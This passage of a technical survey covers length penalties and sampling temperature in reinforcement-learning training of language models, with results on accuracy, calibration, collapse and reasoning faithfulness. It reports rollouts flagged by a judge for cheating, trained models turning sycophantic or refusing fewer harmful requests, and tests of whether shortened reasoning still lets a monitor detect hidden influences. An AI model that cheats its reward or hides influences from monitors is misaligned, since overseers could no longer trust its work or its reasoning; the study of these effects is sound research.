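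This works problem by problem, so the model can learn to solve arithmetic problems briefly while still exploring on competition problems. LACONIC's penalty is also conditional, but it depends on average length and is removed when that average stays within the budget. DAPO's penalty applies only near the length limit, which may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to stop runaway responses. A developer who wants shorter answers to easy questions needs a condition based on accuracy. However, a penalty that applies only to all-correct groups may act at full strength if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

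### What model reports disclose

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a length penalty used in a much larger training run than any of these experiments. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Its reinforcement learning generated over 100 million rollouts for mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks.

Beam combines a linear length penalty with a reasoning-effort setting, which the model receives as an input and which sets the rollout's budget. If a rollout exhausts the budget, training ends it and gives no reward for correctness. The linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct responses. The team varied the setting during training so that the model would learn to adapt its token use. This resembles L1, but Beam's budget is a ceiling, and the penalty gives the model a reason to stay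 well below it.

On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the trained model scored higher than its starting point at comparable lengths and gained more from extra effort. The final model solved 41% of tasks on the first attempt at an effort of 512, compared with 35% for a version from about four-fifths of the way through the run. The team added harder software tasks between those two versions, and the report doesn't include a comparison with a run that had no penalty, so we can't use the gain to judge how well the penalty works. The report's description of the penalty also omits the coefficient.

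Beam also applies its length penalty to failed attempts. If a judge model finds that a rollout cheated, the rollout loses its correctness reward but keeps its length penalty, so it scores the same as a failed attempt of equal length. Lee and colleagues call penalizing failed attempts for length structurally prone to collapse, yet Beam's response lengths stayed broadly stable on any given mixture of tasks. Later in the run, the median length varied by less than 5% within each phase.

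The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The Reflection Team removed problems that all or most rollouts failed and problems that all or most solved. Length determines most of the advantage in those groups. The report calls its algorithm "GRPO-style", so it is unclear whether it divides by the standard deviation. A developer who copied the linear penalty without the filtering might get a very different result.

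Other developers also disclose only part of their methods. The Kimi Team published its formula and the order of its training phases but not the value of the weight. *Apriel-Reasoner* explains its penalty near the limit and its adjustment for difficulty. None of these descriptions would let another developer copy a coefficient with confidence. The worked examples of groups show why a coefficient would mean little without the group size, the mix of problems and the rule for scaling advantages.

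## What a length penalty can damage, and how to test for it

A length penalty can shorten responses as intended and still make a model worse at something the developer didn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. Once added length stops increasing the reward, the policy raises its score through another feature that the reward model favours, such as a confident tone.

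### A penalty that lowered factual accuracy

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four rollouts per prompt, a cap of 256 tokens per response and a β of 0.02. They ran each penalty with four random seeds, for twelve runs in total.

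They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model answers in its own words. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated the probability that it was right. In a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they challenged the model's answers and counted how many correct ones it abandoned.

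| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answer given more confidence than wrong | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

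Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

The stronger penalty made responses 17% shorter but lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. Accuracy stayed at 56% in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the loss, not reinforcement learning in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this, because MMLU showed no such loss. With the weaker penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Sycophancy didn't change significantly with either penalty.

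Lamparth and colleagues describe the policy as overconfident. The difference between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Average confidence rose by only 4 points.

They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and tends to get low scores from reward models anyway. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how strongly the reward model favoured confidence in the shortened responses, and less hedging wouldn't explain why the answers themselves became wrong. They also didn't count refusals, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty did damage, but weaker evidence that the policy had switched to exploiting the reward model's bias towards confidence.

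The demonstration also covers only one 3-billion-parameter model, with one reward model and one set of prompts. A larger model might be damaged less, or in a different way. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about three points either way, so most of that range reflects differences between seeds.

### Why tests on fixed responses can miss the damage

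Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. They check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. During training, however, the reward model scores responses that the policy writes, and these depend on the starting model.

Suppose a model can answer an obscure question with either a hedged correct answer or a confident wrong one. The reward model gives the hedged answer 1.3, of which 0.3 is for its extra length, and gives the confident answer 1.2. The length bias happens to offset a bias towards confidence, so removing only the length bias would make the wrong answer score higher, 1.2 to 1.0.

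The effect of the corrected reward on the policy depends on the starting model. If that model gives the confident wrong answer 30% of the time, the formula for the best policy with a β of 0.1 changes the rate to 14% under the original reward and 76% under the corrected one. The rate stays at zero under both rewards if the starting model never gives that answer. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so it gets the same score on any fixed set of responses.

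Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which one correction has four different outcomes:

- it improves the policy cleanly
- it improves the policy but also shifts another unwanted feature
- it shifts another unwanted feature without improving the policy
- it lowers quality without shifting another unwanted feature

All results on the fixed responses are identical in the four cases, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of every response.

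The proof assumes that training reaches the best policy under a fixed KL penalty. It shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Tests on fixed responses still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of PPO training.

The four outcomes are defined by how policies trained with and without the correction differ in quality and in other features, so an evaluator can tell which outcome occurred by sampling from both. This requires a sound measure of quality and a list of features to watch. MMLU alone would have been a poor measure of quality in the GRPO experiment, and the test can't detect changes in features that aren't on the list.

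Lamparth and colleagues also retested the local regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, described earlier as an option for developers who see only a reward model's scores. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, but among responses to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

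When five reward models each picked the best of 64 responses to GSM8K problems, the correction lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other four models' accuracy by less than a point. The test used one untuned setting of the regression, so a better setting might avoid the loss. A developer who uses this correction should still check it within prompts, because correlations within a prompt are the better guide to training.

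Their survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found that none had enough evidence to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from the retests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve, including ODIN, FiMi-RM, Rc-BT and the counterfactual pairs described earlier, improved the policy on some measure but didn't adequately track other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. The survey shows a gap in testing, but it doesn't show that most of these corrections do harm.

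### Collapse to very short answers

On tasks with checkable answers, a strong length penalty can shorten reasoning until the model is mostly guessing. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and subtracted 0.005 points per token from every response, right or wrong, so a correct 200-token response received a total reward of zero.

The first two columns of numbers are the results on GSM8K. The others are estimates of the average reward based on those results, assuming that right and wrong answers were equally long.

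| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reward if every answer pays | Reward if only correct answers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The estimated reward rose as accuracy fell, because using fewer tokens added more reward than the lost correct answers took away. If the length penalty had applied only to correct answers, the same change would have lowered the reward. A reward that prioritizes correctness therefore removes much of the incentive to collapse.

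The result comes from one high coefficient, so it can't establish that a length penalty on written reasoning isn't enough, though *Selective Latent Thinking* presents it as evidence of that. Peng and colleagues note that the coefficient should be small enough to keep length from dominating the reward. Applying a length penalty only to correct answers isn't a complete safeguard, since one of the runs described earlier collapsed with only a brevity bonus for correct answers.

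Models often start to stop reasoning early on easy problems, where a rollout that skips straight to the answer is frequently right and gets the highest reward because it is short. Training reinforces this habit, which carries over to problems that need the skipped steps. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case on MATH-500, which has five levels of difficulty. A model trained under a length penalty without the paper's safeguards scored 96% on the easiest level and 7% on the hardest.

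Their remedy has two parts. The first reduces the penalty as the share of correct rollouts falls, reaching zero when every rollout is wrong. Under their formula, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one in the same group. The second protects the start of the reasoning. Early in training, each rollout begins with up to 512 tokens from a short solution by the original model, and this opening shrinks to zero over 100 steps.

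With both the difficulty adjustment and the protected opening, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 56% fewer tokens across four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. It scored 93.1% on MATH-500, compared with 80.2% without the difficulty adjustment and 90.2% without the protected opening. Doubling the opening to 1,024 tokens lowered the score to 90.3%. Feng and colleagues explain that an opening that long often contained the whole solution, so the model could copy the answer.

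A model can give very short responses without having collapsed. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut a Qwen2.5 model's responses from 115 tokens to 17 on a yes-or-no task about flawed stories, while accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. Collapse can also happen without a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. A developer who sees short, poor answers after adding a penalty can't assume that the penalty caused them.

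### What a fixed budget gains and loses

A cap on rollout length during training also discourages long reasoning, even when the reward has no length term. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trained under such a cap is later allowed more tokens. They trained three small models with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025.

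The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B at four token budgets. All the trained versions had an 8,000-token cap during training. In the last row, training made each cut-off rollout give an answer and scored that answer, instead of giving the rollout zero.

| Training | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
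| GRPO with DAPO's overlength penalty | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 32.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forced answers | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

Compared with the original model, the model trained with plain GRPO scored 41 points higher at the training budget of 8,000 tokens but 22 points lower at 64,000. A test at 16,000 tokens would still have put the trained model 22 points ahead. Zavidnyi and colleagues use the term "budget internalisation" for this loss of the ability to use extra tokens. Their main comparison trained each of three models at two token caps, with three seeds per cap. All 18 runs improved on the original model near the cap and fell behind it at larger budgets.

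Part of the gain comes from finishing within the token limit, since the original Qwen model ran out of tokens on 95% of its AIME responses when limited to 8,000. But training also taught the model to reason more compactly. Forcing the original model to answer after 4,000 tokens raised its AIME accuracy by only 9 points, whereas training with a 4,000-token cap raised it by 35.

Making the model continue doesn't restore the lost ability. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it resume, up to four times. The model used about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy at a 64,000-token budget didn't improve.

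They traced the effect to the treatment of cut-off reasoning. GRPO's division by response length didn't cause it, since Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, still lost 23 points at 64,000 tokens. When trained on the easier GSM8K problems, where few rollouts reached the cap, the model lost only 7 points but gained only 12 at 8,000 tokens.

A test without reinforcement learning also suggests that the damage comes from training on interrupted reasoning rather than short reasoning. The original model was trained to imitate its own correct solutions, all with at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Training on solutions that had ended naturally did not reduce accuracy at 64,000 tokens, but training on solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens and completed with a forced answer reduced it by 38 points.

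None of the variants kept both the gain at the training budget and the original accuracy at 64,000 tokens. How much this matters depends on the task. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored one point below the original at 64,000 tokens, but its average response shrank from about 38,300 tokens to 8,300, a trade few developers would object to. The models had only four to five billion active parameters and most of the variants had a single run, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

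### Is shorter reasoning a poorer record?

People can use a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer. Removing repetition may make the reasoning easier to follow, but removing steps makes the record less complete. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how training for shorter reasoning affects these checks in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained each of three models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in three separate ways, using a fixed length cap, a requested length, or the Kimi Team's comparison of lengths within each group. They tested the requested-length models at three lengths, which gave 15 settings.

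They measure faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's other answers. A second model sees one question and the tested model's answer, then predicts the tested model's answer to a similar question, first without the reasoning and then with it. If the reasoning raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 percentage points it could have added, so the score is 30%.

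The original models scored between 30% and 38%, and the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. On Olmo3-7B, training to a requested length shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the score from 38% to around 21%. But on Qwen3-8B, the Kimi penalty shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised the score from 30% to 33%.

Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers. A model that answers the same question differently each time is hard to predict, even if its reasoning is complete. Across the settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

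In one task, the models predicted diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo model gave glucose as the deciding factor, and its predictions followed glucose almost perfectly. After training, it still gave glucose as the deciding factor, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably. This is arguably worse than a missing step, because the explanation looks complete and a reader has no reason to distrust it.

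Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning revealed outside influence. They added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, and had a monitoring model try to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. Another test used information about what the user wanted to hear. The trained models acknowledged these influences about as often as the original models did, although detection could worsen when the reasoning became extremely short. An acknowledgement may take only a sentence, which would explain why shorter reasoning often still includes it.

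These results compare trained models with the originals, so the extra mathematics training could have caused some of the inconsistency. The evidence on what a penalty removes is also mixed. In *PACE*, the share of reasoning spent on verification fell from 14.0% to 9.8%. Responses on the same exams were less than half their original length, so total verification probably fell by about two-thirds. Accuracy held up, which suggests that much of the lost verification was redundant, but a person inspecting the solution has fewer checks to follow.

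Evidence on readability is thin. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), language models condensed existing reasoning, and another model judged about 98% of the results faithful to the originals. Missing key steps were among the main faults in the rest. This shows that reasoning can often be condensed without losing its content, but a policy under a length penalty isn't instructed to preserve that content. All these tests also used language models as readers, so the results can't show whether people find the shorter reasoning harder to follow.

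### A test procedure

The most important comparison is with an unpenalised control, a model trained identically except that the length coefficient is zero. Comparing with the original model isn't enough, because the length-trained model has also had additional training. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B trained to follow length targets refused 59% of harmful requests, compared with 69% for the original, while its multilingual accuracy rose by two points. That comparison can't separate the effect of the length term from that of the additional training. Telling the original model to be concise lowered its refusals to 63%, which suggests that brevity may be part of the cause.

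Both the penalised model and the control need several seeds. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, four seeds were enough to detect a 15-point loss on TriviaQA but not a four-point one. The developer should report every seed, since an average can hide one collapsed run. Testing several penalty strengths is also worthwhile, because Nohara and colleagues found that the best strength varied with the method and the model.

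For checkable tasks, the developer should sort problems into fixed groups before training, based on how often the original model solves them. Accuracy on the hardest group is the best early warning of collapse. The test should also cover several token budgets, up to one large enough for the original model to finish nearly all its responses. For Qwen3.5-4B on AIME, that budget was 64,000 tokens, eight times the larger training cap.

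Several further tests should use the policy's own responses:

- Factual accuracy: ask questions that need an answer in the model's own words, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
- Confidence: ask for a probability with each answer, and compare it with accuracy among both confident and doubtful answers.
- Sycophancy: challenge correct answers, and also ask for advice in situations where the user is at fault.
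- Consistency: ask the same question about ten times, and check whether the answers agree with one another and with the stated reasons.

The advice test is useful because agreement can be shorter than criticism, so a length penalty could favour it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, they found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. They found no significant rise in sycophancy in their GRPO experiment, but the starting model already abandoned 65% of correct answers when challenged, which left less room for an increase.

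If any of these results is worse than the control's, the developer can repeat the training with a weaker penalty, such as a quarter or half of the original. If a weaker penalty produces better answers than the control, the original penalty was too strong. If the answers are worse at every strength tested, the penalty is probably removing useful content, and the developer needs another way to identify padding.

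## How sampling temperature affects the quality of training data

What a model learns depends on its training text as well as on the reward, and a sampling temperature that is too high or too low can harm that text. A high temperature introduces more errors, which do the most damage in long responses, while a low temperature makes the examples more alike. Developers face this trade-off both when they sample rollouts for reinforcement learning and when they generate a fixed training set.

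### The temperature formula

Before it writes each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the sampler draws that token with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
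|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 can lower the most likely token's probability by less than a quarter while making the third most likely token almost six times as likely as before.

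Language model vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given step. Suppose one token is right and 100,000 others have logits 15 lower. The wrong tokens then have a combined probability of 0.005% at a temperature of 0.7, 3% at 1, 49% at 1.3 and 98% at 2. Real distributions are more complicated, but the example shows how a model can write normally at one temperature and produce gibberish at a slightly higher one.

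### Errors build up with length

Suppose each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being a damaging error. The probability that a response of $n$ tokens contains no such error is then $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. If a higher temperature triples the error rate, the probability for 1,000 tokens falls to 5%.

The calculation is only a rough guide because real errors are neither independent nor always permanent. One garbled word can make the next more likely, and a reasoning model may correct an earlier mistake. Some tokens also matter far more than others, since one wrong digit can make an answer incorrect when many odd word choices would not. Still, the calculation explains why a temperature that works for short answers may be too high for long ones.

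Temperature also affects length directly, because a response ends when the sampler draws a token that marks the end. A higher temperature can make the sampler stop too early or miss an obvious place to stop. The SAGE experiments suggested that even ordinary sampling can miss a good stopping point.

### Too little variety at low temperature

Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably make responses shorter, because a model that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) can get stuck in a loop. A looping response is nearly all padding and runs until it reaches the token limit. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 to 61% of reasoning traces on two sets of mathematics problems ended in a loop under greedy decoding. Accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower than when the model sampled from a small pool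 of likely tokens.

Another risk is that the examples are near-duplicates, so the thousandth teaches the model little that the first hundred didn't. The equivalent problem in reinforcement learning is a GRPO group with too little variety, which may contain no short correct rollout for a length penalty to reinforce. If the three tokens in the table begin three different approaches to a problem, the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes at least one of the two less likely approaches is 14% at a temperature of 0.5, 68% at 1 and 96% at 2.

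No single temperature suits every token. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forks from locks in code. At a fork, such as the start of a function, a loop and a recursive call may both be good choices. At a lock, such as the value after "if n ==", only one continuation is right. A high temperature gives useful variety at forks but causes errors at locks, and a low temperature reduces both the variety and the errors.

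### Tests that train on the generated data

The best way to judge a temperature for training data is to train a model on the data. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 1,000 examples for each task at each of three temperatures, then trained the same model on each set. The tasks were answering questions from Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and medical abstracts (PubMedQA), and predicting the output of a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

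| Task | Test questions | Untrained | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100 | 33% | 42% | 50% | 49% |
| PubMedQA | 100 | 53% | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench | 442 | 18.6% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.1% |

The lowest temperature did best on two tasks and worst on the third. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. With 442 questions and an accuracy near 20%, the margin is about 4 points. The differences between temperatures could therefore all be due to chance, especially since each result comes from a single dataset.

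Zhu and colleagues also measured quality and diversity separately. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o failed to pick out a generated example from among three real ones, and diversity by how similar the examples were in meaning. On the programming task, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the quality measure from 33% to 53% but also raised the average similarity from 0.365 to 0.450. On HotpotQA, quality rose from 76% to 83% and similarity hardly changed, yet the trained model's accuracy was lower, so these measures can't replace training a model on the data.

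The choice of model may matter more than the temperature. Zhu and colleagues had two 70-billion-parameter Llama models write school mathematics problems, sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.7 and the instruction-tuned model at 1.0. The base model's problems were still more varied (average similarity 0.31, against 0.42 for the instruction-tuned model's), but they also contained more mistakes. Their method, BARE, therefore has a base model write each example and an instruction-tuned model correct it.

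A small Llama model trained on 1,000 of these corrected problems scored 29.8% on 500 GSM8K questions, compared with 25.4% when the instruction-tuned model wrote both the first drafts and the corrections. When GPT-4o made the corrections, the scores were 35.8% and 30.8%. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but both favour the more varied drafts. It is less clear how much correction helped, because the paper gives two scores, 17.8% and 22.4%, for training on the instruction-tuned model's uncorrected problems. The Llama model scored 21.8% before any of this training.

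In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation*, Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compared sampling temperatures on a grading task. They trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether tutors had responded well to a student from another culture. They trained it first on 51 answers graded by people, then on up to 250 that GPT-4o wrote at a temperature of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. The test set had 256 answers graded by people.

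Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.744 before the generated answers were added and peaked at 0.774, with 200 answers generated at a temperature of 0.5. Borchers and colleagues say the improvement was probably not statistically significant. The peak was also the best of about 40 results on the same test set, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Data from lower temperatures gave steadier gains that levelled off sooner, while data from higher temperatures kept helping for longer but less predictably. This fits the trade-off between quality and variety, though the study is too small to confirm it.

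Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the model on those solutions without checking whether they were correct. After this training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 55.3% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, up from 42.4%.

They also varied the temperature used to write the training data, $T_{\text{train}}$, and the one used in testing, $T_{\text{eval}}$. Training on text sampled at $T_{\text{train}}$ teaches the model to reproduce the flattened distribution, so its logits become roughly $z_i/T_{\text{train}}$. Sampling from the trained model divides them again, which gives

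$$p_i\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{eval}}}\right).$$

A model that learned perfectly from data sampled at a temperature of 2 would therefore write at a temperature of 1 the way the original model wrote at 2. The errors in the data would become part of its normal behaviour. In runs that sampled from the whole vocabulary, the product of the two temperatures explained about 75% of the variation in scores, and scores were highest when the product was about 1.2.

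The highest score in this sweep, 49.7%, came from a training temperature of 2 with sampling restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Zhang and colleagues got better results with this kind of restriction, called truncation, than with any temperature alone. Changing the temperature of the original model moved its score only between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the gain came mainly from training. The sweep covers one model on one benchmark, and the best setting is the one that happened to score highest there.

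### Tests of the generated text alone

Most studies of temperature measure whether a model's own answers are right. This takes less compute than training on the answers, but it can't show how useful they would be as training data. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models on 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

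In the six fragile models, the share of responses that reached the token limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share of wrong answers didn't rise. In a sample of Llama 3.1's responses, all those that reached the limit at temperature 1.3 had degenerated into nonsense, while all those that reached it at 0.7 were still coherent. Further training can change how fragile a model is. Hermes-3, built on the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19 points, while Llama lost 38.

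Truncation clearly helped only where temperature had already harmed performance. At 0.7 and 1.0, it did not clearly improve the robust models, though La Rosa used too few questions to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. At 1.3, every truncation method improved the fragile models.

Roush and colleagues studied longer outputs from 29 open-weight models and recorded how many candidate tokens each method kept at each step. The table gives the median number kept for ten models writing fiction. The last two columns show how many of 100 real software issues an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

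| Method | Tokens it keeps | Pool at temperature 1 | Pool at temperature 2 | Resolved at 1 | Resolved at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | All | All | All | 34 | 0 |
| Top-k | The 50 likeliest | About 50 | About 50 | 37 | 0 |
| Top-p | The likeliest, up to a total probability of 90% | 2 | About 90,000 | 36 | 0 |
| Min-p | Those at least a tenth as likely as the top token | 1 | 14 | 35 | 16 |
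| Top-nσ | Those with logits within one standard deviation of the highest | 1 | 1 | 36 | 51 |

The choice of sampling method made little difference at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 2 it determined whether the agent worked at all. One stray character can make a command unreadable to the computer, and agents using top-p produced several unreadable commands within their first few turns.

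A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so top-p needs more tokens to reach 90% and its pool grows. Top-nσ's pool stays the same because temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number. In the three-token example, the standard deviation is about 1.6 at a temperature of 1, so top-nσ keeps only tokens with logits above 2.4. At a temperature of 2, the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the cut-off is 1.2, so top-nσ again keeps only the first token.

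To check that the growing pool of candidate tokens was causing the damage, Roush and colleagues chose the pool at a temperature of 1 and applied the higher temperature only within it. Min-p then maintained its writing quality at temperatures up to 3, but top-p recovered only partly because its pool already included many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps. Popular programs differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first, so the same settings can produce very different training data.

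Sampling from a small pool of tokens can make a model repeat itself. When Roush and colleagues forced models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction, top-nσ ended in a loop 71% of the time at a temperature of 2. A penalty on repeated phrases removed many of the loops at a temperature of 1, but a judge model rated the text no better, so the penalty mostly replaced exact repetition with more varied padding. One exception to the main finding is Gemma-4-31B, which worked about equally well with every method at a temperature of 1.5, apparently because its distribution stays sharply peaked.

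### Unreadable reasoning at high temperature

In reinforcement learning, a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, so training can reinforce oddities that a high temperature introduces. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report from a 2025 research programme, describes training small reasoning models using GRPO with five rollouts per question. Some runs combined a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many tokens.

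On GSM8K, these runs kept or improved their accuracy while the reasoning filled with foreign words, fragments of code and other nonsense. Correct, readable steps still appeared amid the nonsense. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the reasoning contained little or no nonsense.

The entropy bonus may also have acted as a hidden length reward, because the project summed it over the whole response. At a temperature of 1, the three-token distribution has an entropy of about 0.44. With the project's coefficient of 0.005, about 450 such tokens would add one point to the reward, as much as a correct answer usually does. The project didn't report whether responses got longer in these runs.

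But the bonus can't be the only cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without it, at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from a larger mathematics collection, also began to write nonsense, even when sampled at a temperature of 1. The researchers couldn't explain why this happened here and not on GSM8K. One suggestion is that the model first sharpened its distribution to cope with the high temperature and then slowly learned to tolerate the noise.

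Higher temperature also worsened the effects of another bad incentive. When the project reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting point, some models solved the problem correctly and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. At a temperature of 0.3, models with the same incentive often stayed readable throughout.

The nonsense looks like padding, but nobody tested whether deleting it would reduce accuracy. The project cites an experiment in which removing unreadable passages from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning made its answers much less accurate. The project's own models were small and its conditions deliberately extreme, so the results are a reason to inspect rollouts at high temperatures but can't be used to predict what ordinary training will produce.

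### A procedure for choosing the settings

Temperature and truncation interact, so a developer should test them together:

1. Generate a small batch of responses at temperatures such as 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. At each one, try no truncation, top-p, and a method whose pool stays small. Note whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation.
2. Read a sample from each batch, and drop any setting that produces many loops, garbled passages or unfinished responses.
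3. Generate a full set from the same prompts with each remaining setting. Filter out bad examples and remove exact and near duplicates.
4. Record the distribution of lengths before and after each of these steps, both overall and for each prompt.
5. Train the same small model on each set, with several seeds, and measure both its accuracy and the length of its responses.

The developer should compare training sets sampled at different temperatures twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal numbers of tokens. Otherwise, a set of longer examples might produce a better model only because it provides more text to train on. Reliably detecting a five-point difference in accuracy takes roughly 1,600 test questions when accuracy is near 50%, though fewer may be enough if both models answer the same ones. If another model will later rewrite the examples, the developer should also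 choose the temperature for that step, since each rewrite samples the text again.

### How filtering changes length

Removing responses that contain errors can lower the average response length, even if the filter doesn't use length as a criterion. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 of 5,000 tokens, with the 0.1% error rate per token from earlier. The filter keeps about 368 of the short responses and 7 of the long ones. The average length falls from 3,000 tokens to about 1,070, and the remaining training data contains almost no long responses.

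Removing unfinished responses has a similar effect. In La Rosa's tests, OLMo-3 reached the 1,024-token limit on 47% of MMLU-Pro questions at a temperature of 0.7. If most of those responses were coherent, as they were for Llama, discarding them would remove sound reasoning just because it was long. A higher limit would let many of them finish, but it would help little with the nonsense that appears at a temperature of 1.3.

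Filters can also favour long examples. In the earlier example, half of the eight rollouts included written steps, and keeping only the six correct rollouts raises that share to two-thirds. That may be desirable, since the steps improved accuracy. Favouring length is harder to justify when the filter is a reward model that scores padded answers higher. If it picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the answers have 200 and 500 tokens, the average length of the selected answers rises from 350 tokens to 380.

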